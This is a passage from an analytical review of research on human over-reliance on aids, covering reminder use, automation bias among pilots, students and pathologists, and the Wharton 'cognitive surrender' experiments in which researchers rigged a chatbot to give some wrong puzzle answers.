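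There is less evidence on whether reminders weaken the general ability to remember. Scarampi and Gilbert found that setting reminders had no effect on how well people did without them shortly afterward. A newer journal study, which Setionago (2026) covered for PsyPost in *Relying on reminders could be weakening your memory skills*, suggests that reminders may deprive people of chances to learn to remember unaided. In their 2022 review, Gilbert and colleagues thought fears of lasting decline were overstated because they were based on short experiments. They were more worried that an older person might refuse reminders to keep their memory fit, and so give up an aid that cuts forgetting from 45% to 5%. In one study they reviewed, people aged 65 to 84 overestimated their memory and did worse than younger adults even when they could set reminders, so using an aid too little can also be a problem.

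### Choosing to ask a chatbot

Several recent experiments have measured the same choice with AI as the aid. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, using tasks that don't obviously require help, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medalist. In the first study, 498 people did four tasks each, with a chatbot built into the page below the answer box, and used it on 47% of the tasks. A separate group, who only said how they would prefer to do each task, chose AI for 33%. For the easier tasks, the figures were 38% and 20%. The gap suggests that people in general expect to use AI less than they do, although it does not show that any individual misjudged their own habits, because the two groups contained different people.

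In the second study, people expected AI to save them an average of 55.7 seconds per task. When the researchers randomly assigned other participants to work with or without it, AI saved 7.5 seconds, too little to distinguish from zero. On the easier tasks, it made people ten seconds slower. People estimated their unaided time quite accurately, but they expected to need 43 seconds with AI and took 86. Writing the prompt took more than half of that time, and a faster model would not shorten this step. AI reduced the effort people reported, though by less than they expected. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) also found that AI reliably saved effort but not time, and proposes that a task feels shorter when it is easier. If so, people may be mistaking saved effort, which they value, for saved time.

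The third study resembles Scarampi and Gilbert's test of habit. Yu and colleagues assigned 592 people to start with two tasks using AI, two tasks alone, or a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the chatbot available. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, even though they had just had the chance to find out. Starting alone did not reduce AI use relative to the questionnaire group, so people seem to form a habit of using AI more easily than a habit of working without it. The researchers measured the effect only minutes later, so it may not last.

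Confidence also affects whether people delegate to AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people who were more confident in their own judgment delegated less, but their belief in the AI's accuracy had a stronger influence. Confidence mattered only once people had some experience of the task, and their confidence before the first trial did not clearly predict whether they would delegate. This extends the metacognitive account, since people deciding whether to use an aid have to judge the aid as well as themselves.

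Recording only whether people open a chatbot doesn't show how they use it. Yu and colleagues counted as users some participants who asked the chatbot only out of curiosity or to check an answer they already had. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), which found that feedback about people's own thinking reduced their offloading to an AI assistant, comes closer to distinguishing AI use that helps people think from use that replaces their thinking. Some participants in that experiment earned 10 points for a correct answer if they worked alone or with guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the complete answer. Even if the assistant were always right, a person choosing between the complete answer and working alone would earn more points on average by asking only if their own chance of success was below one in ten.

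Research on offloading has rarely tested an aid that returns a finished judgment, which may be wrong. When a player moves a circle to the left edge of the box as a reminder, its position records a decision the player has already made, so it is wrong only if the player was. Players can also learn from a few rounds how well reminders work, whereas a chatbot that adds two numbers correctly may still fail on the next question. Yu and colleagues did use a chatbot that returned finished answers, but they measured time and effort. In their second study, they discarded incorrect and careless responses, about 5% of those from people working alone and 2% of those from people using AI, so we can't tell from their timings how often people would have repeated a wrong answer from the chatbot.

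## Experiments on automation bias: missed problems and wrong advice followed

Cockpit computers detect faults and recommend responses. Unlike the reminders in the circle game, they can be wrong even when the user has made no mistake. In the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and their colleagues studied how people respond when that happens. Their paper *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of professional pilots, defined the term as "omission and commission errors" that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, so a person with automation bias relies on the computer's signal, or the lack of one, instead of checking for themselves.

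Shaw and Nave's claim that automation bias concerns only specific errors fits just half of this definition, because the other half gives the cause of the errors.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, illustrate an omission error with a plane on autopilot that drifts from its planned altitude. The system gives no alert, and the pilot, who is counting on one, does not compare the altimeter with the flight plan, though they show different heights. A pilot makes a commission error if the computer wrongly recommends shutting down an engine and the pilot does so, although the gauges show the engine is healthy.

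In both cases the pilot could have found out that the automation was wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues consider this essential to automation bias, so a pilot who follows a wrong instruction when nothing contradicts it has made an error but has not shown automation bias. They also require that a person with the right training could recognize the contrary evidence in practice, which excludes a reading that an overworked pilot has no time to find.

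Complacency is a related failure in which people monitor an automated system too little. Researchers test for it by checking whether people detect fewer malfunctions when a machine is in control than when they do the job by hand. A pilot who stops checking the altimeter is complacent even if the plane holds its altitude. Automation bias, however, can be observed only when there is a problem to act on or a wrong instruction to refuse.

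### Students in a simulated cockpit

People who miss a problem that their automated aid did not announce might have missed it without the aid too. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick therefore compared students who had an aid with students who had none, in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka describes it in detail in *Automation*, a final report to NASA. Eighty undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever the plane passed a marker on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them how to respond.

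The flights contained 100 events, and the aid failed on twelve. On six of those it stayed silent, and on the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, and that the gauges and map were always right. Afterward, everyone in the aided group remembered that those instruments were accurate.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
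|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 that the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | no instructions |
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it left out, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

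Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the gap between the groups as a warning about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall. It gave them about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and cost them about 6 on the twelve where it failed. That is a gain of roughly 0.13 responses for each event the aid handled correctly and a loss of roughly 0.52 for each failure. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would stop being useful once its failure rate *f* satisfied

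0.13 × (1 − *f*) = 0.52 × *f*, so *f* ≈ 0.20.

By this count, an aid that fails on 12 events in 100 is still worth having. But the count weights all events equally, and wrongly stopping an engine is more serious than missing a map marker.

Students with the aid found the task as difficult as those without it, reported as much effort, and were no better at tracking the target. People set too many reminders partly to avoid effort, but these students relied on the aid even though they noticed no saving in effort.

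Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map markers made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. They answered the question about responsibility after the flights, so the correlations do not show whether feeling less responsible led to the errors. The results are still relevant to cognitive surrender because Shaw and Nave's formal definition includes giving up responsibility.

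### Professional pilots

Training has only partly protected people from these errors. In a 1992 simulator study by Mosier, Palmer and Degani, which Jovchevski and colleagues recount, pilots had to deal with an engine fire. An automated checklist advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not burning, and 75% of that group did so. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automated checklist accounts for about 50 of the 75 percentage points.

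Experience did not reliably help either. In the 1998 study, the more experienced pilots were more likely to make omission errors. Perhaps years of flying with reliable automation had taught them that usually nothing is wrong when the system gives no alert.

In the same study, holding pilots accountable for how they used the automation made no significant difference to how careful they were. Mosier and colleagues later reanalyzed the data and found that pilots who said they felt accountable had checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. This second finding is weaker evidence, because the researchers had not planned the comparison and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to check and to feel accountable.

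Accountability worked better with students, who showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). Pilots are already responsible for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter may have little to add to their sense of responsibility. If so, accountability should help most when people feel that little depends on them, as may well be the case for people solving puzzles in an online survey.

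### A second person, a warning and a lesson

Airliners carry two pilots partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. Skitka and colleagues tested this safeguard with 144 students, of whom 48 flew alone and the rest in pairs. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the students who flew alone. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, which imitated a real co-pilot's other duties but must have taken some of their attention.

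The experiment also varied the students' training. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another learned that they had to check them. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them. Half the students in each group saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

Neither the order to check nor the word on the screen made a significant difference. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 among those who had learned only that they could check. That reduction is useful, but they still followed more than two in five. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six across all the students. This makes sense, since a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the lesson,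 but nothing prompts them when the system fails to alert them to a problem.

### Not looking, or looking and not using

Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer anyway. Skitka tried to separate these explanations with written scenarios that showed people both the gauges' reading and the computer's, so that no one could miss either.

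In the first scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane with two engines when they heard a bang and smelled smoke. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, but the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to turn off under 18 combinations of computer reliability, gauge reliability and distance to the nearest airport. Skitka scored each choice +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, so the students had no overall preference for the computer. They mostly followed whichever source was more reliable.

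Another 130 students, who considered either an overheating car or an overheating nuclear reactor, also showed no overall preference for the computer. In these scenarios, one source recommended doing something and the other implied doing nothing. People tended to favor action whichever source recommended it, especially when acting was safe or when failing to act could be dangerous. This makes the flight experiments harder to interpret, because the aid's wrong instructions always called for an action and the gauges usually called for none. Some of the students who seemed to obey the computer may just have preferred acting to doing nothing.

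Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions because they did not check them. The scenarios support this, but they gave students exact figures for how reliable each source was, for example that the computer was right 80% of the time and the gauges 90%. Real users rarely have such figures. A pilot who must guess how reliable the computer is could look at the gauges and still decide that the gauges are wrong.

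In an influential 2010 account, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of too much trust in an automated system, with attention as the link between them. People who trust a machine give less attention to the readings that would reveal its mistakes, particularly when they have other things to do. They may then miss a malfunction or follow bad advice without checking. Even people who do look at a contrary reading may not take it in, or may take it in and give it too little weight. Parasuraman and Manzey thought there was too little evidence to say which of these two things happens.

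Researchers have also found that automation bias is more likely when the aid recommends a specific action instead of helping with the analysis, and when it does not indicate how confident it is in each case. A chatbot that gives a finished answer in the same assured tone every time would meet both conditions. A 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera found automation bias among people who were doing only one task, such as reading a scan or a heart trace, so the bias does not require multitasking.

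### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two types of automation bias. They call the bias weak if people follow the machine without checking contrary evidence that they could easily have consulted, and strong if people attend to that evidence and follow the machine anyway. They compare the weak form to negligence and argue that the strong form involves epistemic deference to the machine.

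Their example of the weak form is a 2017 experiment in which Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated computer system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice from the system increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% compared with having no advice. Students made commission errors partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

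For the strong form, they cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues using a trust game. Participants looked at another player's past choices, judged how likely that player was to cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Some received advice before deciding. Among those who thought the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated without advice, compared with 44% when advice labeled as coming from an AI encouraged it. Advice labeled as coming from an expert had no significant effect. Participants had just formed their own judgment, so inattention can hardly explain why so many acted against it.

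One objection to the idea of strong bias is that people who doubt their own judgment may be sensible to defer to the machine. Excluding them would leave only people who are sure the machine is wrong and follow its advice anyway, and there may be very few of those. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the machine's abilities warrant, however confident the user feels. They describe a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy and knows that the scoring system has data on too few people with similarly irregular incomes, but still accepts its rating of high risk.

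The loan officer does seem biased, but that is because he has a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. Most users have no such reason. As with Ana and the restaurant bills, an occasional error does not show that they trusted a reliable system too much.

### Pathologists and an AI's estimates

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested automation bias among 28 specialists who examine tissue samples. All but three were qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated what percentage of the cells in an image were tumor cells. Genetic tests require a certain amount of tumor DNA, so if a pathologist overestimates this percentage, a laboratory may test a sample with too few tumor cells and get a false negative.

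Each specialist judged 20 images alone and, after a two-week break, judged the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, they had only ten seconds for half of the images. The estimates came from a working AI system, with no errors planted by the researchers. The system was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial mistakes on the rest.

They measured automation bias separately from anchoring, which is the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. For automation bias, they counted reversals. One common method of DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumor cells, so they scored an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. A reversal meant that a specialist had been right alone but was wrong with the AI, which was also wrong. For anchoring, they measured how far people moved toward the AI's estimate. The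 usual measure is the weight of advice,

*w* = (*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*),

where *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. The researchers used a variant that cannot fall outside this range.

Suppose that 15% of the cells in an image are tumor cells and a pathologist first estimates 20%. If the AI says 40% and she settles on 30%, she has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. Her answer counts as automation bias because it has crossed the 25% cutoff. If the AI says 28% and she settles on 24%, the weight is again 0.5, but her answer doesn't count as automation bias because it is still on the correct side of the cutoff.

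The specialists made 38 such reversals in 560 aided estimates, or about 7%. In another 29 cases, the AI led them to correct an initial mistake. Their average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to about 12.0, even though the AI moved their estimates across the 25% line in the wrong direction more often than in the right one.

The 7% can't be compared directly with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed, because the two rates have different denominators. Skitka divided by the number of wrong instructions. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all aided estimates, including those where no reversal was possible because the AI was right or the specialist had been wrong from the start. If a reversal had been possible in, say, 110 of the 560 cases, 38 reversals would be a rate of about 35%. The range of 6% to 11% that the researchers quote from a 2012 review of other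 medical fields can't be compared directly with Skitka's 65% either, if those studies counted the way Rosbach and colleagues did.

Some of the reversals may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Pathologists often disagree about tumor cell percentages, and a specialist who judges the same image twice may well give two different answers. No group in this experiment made its second round of estimates without the AI, so we can't tell how many reversals would have happened anyway. The two-week gap also weakens the case for calling these reversals strong automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues do, because a specialist who had forgotten her first estimate was not overruling a judgment she still held.

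### Time pressure, anchoring and experience

There were 19 reversals with the ten-second limit and 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues report that the limit made reversals worse, with an average error of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 otherwise. With so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be due to chance, and the researchers did not test it statistically.

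The evidence that time pressure increased reliance on the AI in general is better, because it draws on nearly all of the estimates. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, average reliance rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it. In a separate statistical model, the weight of the specialists' own first estimates fell from 0.57 without the limit to 0.50 with it, while the weight of the AI's estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

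It is less clear whether this is a bias. If two estimates are independent and about equally good, it is best to average them, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite this benchmark and note that people usually move only about 30% of the way toward advice. By the 0.5 benchmark, the specialists used the AI about as much as they should have. The stronger evidence of anchoring is that they also moved toward the AI's estimate, though less, when it was further from the truth than their own. It seems they noticed something wrong with the poor advice but could not disregard it entirely.

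More experienced specialists relied on the AI less, whereas among the pilots, more experience went with more omission errors. Reliance was about 0.06 lower on the reliance scale at each higher level of experience, or 0.18 lower at the highest of the four levels than at the lowest. Lower reliance is not always better, because an experienced pathologist may also ignore good advice. In a 2023 mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI recommendations made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate, and the least experienced were the most likely to follow them.

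Specialists who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when working with it relied on it more. Average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale once the AI was available. Accuracy also improved, so some of that extra confidence was justified. But a specialist who feels surer because the AI agrees with her has less reason to recheck the image, even when the AI's estimate led her to that answer.

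## The Wharton experiments: design and results

Shaw and Nave planted the AI's mistakes themselves and assigned them to puzzles at random, whereas the pathologists had to deal with whatever mistakes their AI happened to make. So if people did worse with wrong advice than with right advice, it could not be because the AI tended to fail on the hardest puzzles. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments this way, the second with a time limit and the third with pay and feedback.

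### Seven puzzles and a rigged chatbot

Each participant in the experiments faced seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, one at a time. Gizmodo's *‘Cognitive Surrender’ Is a New and Useful Term* gives a well-known example of the type. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The answer is 5 minutes, because each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes however many others are running, but the pattern of the numbers suggests 100 minutes.

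That wording would have been risky to use because many people have seen the test before. In *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, a survey of 2,272 people, 44% had already done the test or something like it, and they scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than the rest. Someone who remembers the widget answer can give it without deliberating or using a chatbot. Shaw and Nave therefore reworded the puzzles and had participants type their answers.

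People with access to AI also had a chat window on the survey page, connected to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They could use it as much as they liked or ignore it. Shaw told The Capitol Forum that they could talk to it about Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards. Instructions hidden from participants took effect only if they asked about the puzzle. The chatbot then gave either the correct answer (an AI-Accurate trial) or the tempting wrong one (an AI-Faulty trial), with a short explanation. For the widget puzzle, a faulty reply would be 100 minutes, perhaps with a remark that twenty times as many widgets take twenty times as long. The type of trial was randomized separately for each puzzle, so most people had some of each.

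Shaw and Nave let participants decide whether, when and how to consult a live chatbot, which Shaw told PsyPost is different from showing everyone an answer labeled as AI-generated. Because use was optional, the researchers could see whether people opened the chatbot, what they asked, and whether they followed or overrode its reply. However, the follow and override rates describe only the trials on which people chose to ask. The accuracy figures don't have this limitation, because they cover every trial on which the chatbot was available, even if it wasn't opened.

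Participants also rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. After the puzzles, they answered three questions about trust in AI and five about need for cognition, and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems. Laboratory participants worked in private cubicles, while online participants had to use a desktop or laptop computer and were told not to use outside help, though some may have done so anyway.

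### Study 1: what happens when the chatbot is wrong

For the first study, 359 people came to a university laboratory. Shaw and Nave had 121 of them work alone and gave the other 238 the chatbot.

People with access to the chatbot consulted it on 54.4% of AI-Accurate trials and 52.8% of AI-Faulty ones. These rates should be close, since people could not know before asking whether the answer would be right. When they did consult it, they followed its answer on 92.7% of the accurate trials and 79.8% of the faulty ones. The lower rate on faulty trials shows that they were not accepting its answers entirely blindly, though they still followed most of the wrong ones.

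People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a gain of 25.2 percentage points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a loss of 14.3 points (the abstract gives 15). Nave told The Capitol Forum that the loss is the key finding. Any source of good advice should raise scores when it is right. But people could have ignored the chatbot, and when it was wrong they scored lower than people without it.

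Shaw and Nave measure the size of the effect with Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions after stretching the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gap of a few points means more than it does in the middle:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

With *p*₁ = 0.710 for accurate trials and *p*₂ = 0.315 for faulty ones, *h* = 2.00 − 1.19 = 0.81. Researchers conventionally call an *h* above 0.8 large.

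Average confidence was 77.0 among people with the chatbot and 65.3 among people without it. Confidence did not fall reliably as people received more wrong answers; each additional faulty trial went with a drop of about one point, which could easily be chance. On the call with The Capitol Forum, Nave said that people were not only more likely to be wrong but "confidently wrong". Study 1 can't quite establish that, because each person gave a single confidence rating for the whole set of puzzles. Someone could have been very sure of five answers and doubtful about the two that the chatbot got wrong. In the third study, people rated their confidence on each puzzle separately.

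### Study 2: a 30-second limit

The second study had 485 participants, 138 in the laboratory and 347 through Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research. Each participant worked on seven puzzles. The chatbot was available for all but one, chosen at random, so that the researchers could see how people did alone. They gave 228 participants 30 seconds per puzzle, with a countdown on the screen, and the other 257 no time limit.

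The time limit did not increase reliance on the chatbot. Shaw and Nave had expected it to, because people who have no time to deliberate should find a ready-made answer more attractive. People consulted the chatbot on 53.9% of trials without the limit and 49.9% with it. They followed faulty advice on 74.6% of consulted trials without the limit and 72.3% with it. The rate at which they followed accurate advice fell more, from 80.3% to 67.4%. Under time pressure, people therefore followed faulty advice at a slightly higher rate than accurate advice, although the test of whether the limit affected the two differently was inconclusive (*p* = 0.10).

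The pathologists in the previous section did rely more on AI when they had only ten seconds. But the AI's estimate was already on their screens, whereas these participants had to write a question, wait for a reply, read it and type an answer. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, writing the prompt took more than half of the time people spent with a chatbot. Some participants may well have consulted the chatbot and then run out of time before entering its answer, which would lower the follow rates. A thirty-second limit could therefore make a chatbot less attractive, even if it also makes thinking harder. When Shaw and Nave later pooled the studies and scored faulty trials as either surrender or offloading, time pressure did appear to favor surrender, but that result depends on the scoring.

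The time limit made people less accurate. On the puzzle without the chatbot, 46.9% of people with unlimited time were right, compared with 32.6% of those with 30 seconds. On the puzzles with the chatbot, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 38.9%. The researchers counted unanswered puzzles as wrong, so part of each drop comes from people running out of time.

Shaw and Nave describe accurate AI as a buffer against time pressure, which is right in the sense that good advice more than made up for the accuracy people lost under the time limit. People who used the chatbot regularly and got good advice solved 71.3% of puzzles under the limit, far more than people solved alone with unlimited time. But good advice did not reduce the loss itself. In the pooled data, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both when there was no chatbot and when the chatbot was right.

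### Study 3: pay and feedback

In the third study, Shaw and Nave tried to make people more careful. They recruited 450 participants through Prolific, again removed the chatbot for one random puzzle, and dropped the time limit. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other group got neither the bonuses nor the feedback. (The description of the method puts 238 people in the paid group and 212 in the other, but the trial counts and combined averages elsewhere in the paper fit only if it was the other way round. The percentages don't depend on this.)

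Pay and feedback raised the override rate on faulty trials from 20.0% to 42.3%. People also followed the chatbot's accurate advice slightly more often, on 92.2% of consulted trials instead of 87.6%, so pay and feedback did not make them suspicious of it in general. The unpaid group barely distinguished good advice from bad, overriding faulty answers only 7.6 percentage points more often than accurate ones, a difference that could be due to chance. In the paid group, the difference was 34.5 points.

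Even so, paid participants who consulted the chatbot on a faulty trial followed it 57.7% of the time. Someone who copied its answer on all six puzzles would, on average, have been told three times that the answer was wrong. Shaw and Nave argue that if people defer to a chatbot mainly because they think it is accurate, such feedback should weaken the habit. It evidently did, though far from completely. The 57.7% figure is an average over the whole session, including the first puzzle, before anyone had received feedback, so it doesn't show whether people still deferred as readily by the end.

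The experiment combined pay with feedback, so it can't show which of them helped. Pay can motivate people to check an answer, while feedback can teach them that the chatbot makes mistakes, and either might have been enough. Sachdeva and Gilbert found that payment reduced excessive use of reminders but did not eliminate it, which suggests that pay had at least some effect here.

| Percentage of puzzles solved | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
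|---|---|---|
| Without the chatbot | 42.4 | 64.2 |
| Chatbot available and set to be right | 68.5 | 81.0 |
| Chatbot available and set to be wrong | 30.7 | 45.5 |

Nave told Wharton Executive Education that a good AI system helps people when it is right and does them no harm when it is wrong. Pay and feedback raised scores in every condition, but did not clearly bring people closer to that standard. Without pay and feedback, people scored 11.7 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they worked alone. With them, the gap was 18.7 points, because scores rose more on the puzzle people did alone than on those where the chatbot was wrong. Each person did only one puzzle without the chatbot, so these estimates are rough and the difference between the two gaps could be chance. Still, there is no sign that wrong advice became less harmful relative to no advice.

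This study also asked people how confident they were after each answer, before any feedback. Confidence averaged 82.2 with the chatbot available and 77.5 without it, and it was about the same whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong. That supports Nave's description better than the single rating in Study 1 did. Confidence was still slightly related to accuracy. A rating ten points higher went with 22% higher odds of being right, equivalent to a rise from a 50% chance to about 55%.

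### Regular users and people who hardly used the chatbot

In Studies 2 and 3, Shaw and Nave also divided participants by how often they consulted the chatbot. They called those who consulted it on two or more puzzles AI-Users and the rest Independents. Study 2 had 315 AI-Users and 170 Independents.

| Percentage of puzzles solved with the chatbot available | AI-Users, chatbot right | AI-Users, chatbot wrong | Gap in points | Independents |
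|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.0 | 20.4 | 59.6 | 51.5 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 71.3 | 12.1 | 59.2 | 34.0 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 77.2 | 26.8 | 50.4 | 44.7 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 84.8 | 40.6 | 44.2 | 64.6 |

The chatbot's hidden setting made no reliable difference to Independents, who seldom used it. In Study 2, they also did about as well as people without access to the chatbot. The setting made a very large difference to AI-Users. Pay and feedback raised their scores by almost 14 points on trials where the chatbot was wrong, but they still scored about 44 points lower on those trials than on trials where it was right.

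The time limit seems to have hurt AI-Users less than Independents. Accuracy fell by eight or nine points among AI-Users and by 17.5 among Independents. This is the best evidence for the buffering idea, but participants chose their own group by deciding whether to use the chatbot. AI-Users who received wrong answers also had little room to get worse, since they were solving only one puzzle in five to begin with.

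### The pooled effect

Shaw and Nave planned in advance to combine the trials from all three studies. They added 81 people who had done Study 1 online as a check on the laboratory results. Cohen's *h* was 0.83 in Study 1 (including these people), 0.86 in Study 2 and 0.78 in Study 3, with an average of 0.82 weighted by the number of trials. The effect was about the same size each time, in the laboratory and online, which is reassuring, but the same team ran all three experiments with the same kind of puzzle.

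They also report an odds ratio of 16.07 (95% confidence interval 11.50 to 22.46) and describe it as correct answers being over 16 times greater when the chatbot was right. This is a ratio of odds, so it doesn't mean that people were 16 times as likely to answer correctly. In Study 1, they were about 2.3 times as likely to solve a puzzle when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong (71.0% against 31.5%). The odds ratio calculated from those two percentages is about 5.3, whereas the statistical model for the same study gives about 14. The model estimates the effect for a typical person on a typical puzzle, and when people differ a lot from one another, that ratio is larger than one based on group averages. Cohen's *h* and the plain percentages show more clearly how much the chatbot's answers changed people's scores.

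The pooled odds ratio was 15.50 under ordinary conditions, 14.28 with the time limit, and 11.05 with pay and feedback. Shaw and Nave conclude that whether the chatbot was right mattered much more than time or motivation. That is true of these experiments, but the comparison depends on the time limit and payment they used. Twenty cents is a small reward, and people might check much more carefully if a mistake could cost them a week's wages.

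The researchers also found what they call a dose-response relationship. The more often people consulted the chatbot, the more puzzles they solved when it was right and the fewer they solved when it was wrong. But participants chose how often to consult it, unlike patients in a drug trial, whose doses are assigned. Heavy users may therefore have differed from light users in other ways that affected their answers.

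### Trust, need for cognition and fluid intelligence

Wharton Executive Education says the differences between people were consistent across the studies. That is accurate for trust in AI, but less so for the other two traits.

| Trait (higher scores) | Study 1 | Study 2 | Pooled studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | Consulted the chatbot more; followed faulty advice more; less accurate on faulty trials | Consulted it more; followed its advice more | Larger gap between accurate and faulty trials |
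| Need for cognition | Consulted it less; more accurate on faulty trials; no clear effect on following | No clear effect on consulting or following | Slightly smaller gap |
| Fluid intelligence | Followed faulty advice less; more accurate on faulty trials; no clear effect on consulting | No clear effect on consulting or following | Smaller gap |

Trust had the strongest effect. In Study 1, people one standard deviation above average in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of following faulty advice. In the pooled data, each standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds ratio between accurate and faulty trials by 2.81. If that ratio is about 16 for someone with average trust, it would be about 45 for someone one standard deviation higher and about 6 for someone one standard deviation lower. It would be about 13 for someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition (a multiplier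 of 0.83) and about 11 for someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence (0.69).

Participants answered the trust questions after finishing the puzzles, so the experiments don't establish that trust came before reliance. People who had relied on the chatbot and believed it had done well might have reported more trust for that reason.

People who enjoy thinking did better on faulty trials in Study 1, apparently because they opened the chatbot less often. When they did open it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes. PsyPost reported that they recognized and rejected wrong answers more often, which fits the pooled analysis but not Study 1 alone. In Study 2, they tended to consult the chatbot less, but the tendency was weak enough to be due to chance.

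Fluid intelligence had a clear effect on how often people followed the chatbot's advice in Study 1 but none in Study 2. However, the Study 1 analysis covered only faulty advice, while the Study 2 analysis combined good and bad advice. People who are good at spotting mistakes should follow good advice more and bad advice less, and these differences could cancel out in the overall rate. The lack of an effect in Study 2 is therefore weak evidence against the earlier finding. Regular users of the chatbot in Study 2 scored about the same on the intelligence test as people who hardly used it (averages of 6.12 and 6.16), so there is no sign that people turned to it because they were less able to solve the puzzles.

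In Study 1, Shaw and Nave also measured the need for cognitive closure, a preference for definite answers over uncertainty. People who scored higher were more likely to adopt the chatbot's answer once they had consulted it, but they did not consult it more often and were not clearly less accurate. The researchers did not measure this trait in the later studies, so nobody has tested whether the result replicates in this setting.

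### Limits the authors state

Shaw and Nave acknowledge that their controlled setting may not represent everyday use of AI, where people have different motives and other people around them. Ana would have friends at the table who might question a bill that seemed wrong. Shaw described the experiments to PsyPost as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map". He and Nave want to run field studies next in medicine, law and education, where mistakes have more serious consequences than a missed bonus.

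They also note that the CRT captures one specific form of reasoning, and recommend testing probability problems, everyday decisions and moral judgments. People might catch fewer of a chatbot's mistakes on moral questions, which may have no quick check that reveals a wrong answer. But people may also care more about their own view on a moral question than about their answer to a CRT problem, and be less willing to let a chatbot replace it.

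Each participant had only one session with the chatbot, so Shaw and Nave don't know whether trust would grow or fade with experience, or how people learn to detect faulty answers. In ordinary use, a person may spend months finding out which questions a chatbot handles well, and the chatbot may remember earlier conversations. Participants in the experiments couldn't learn which questions the chatbot would get wrong, because Shaw and Nave planted its errors at random.

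Finally, the experiments left out many conditions and traits that could matter. Shaw and Nave mention personal accountability and other demands on people's attention, along with age, gender, personality and technical ability. Accountability seems especially likely to matter, since it reduced automation bias among the students Skitka studied.

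## What the Wharton measurements can and cannot show

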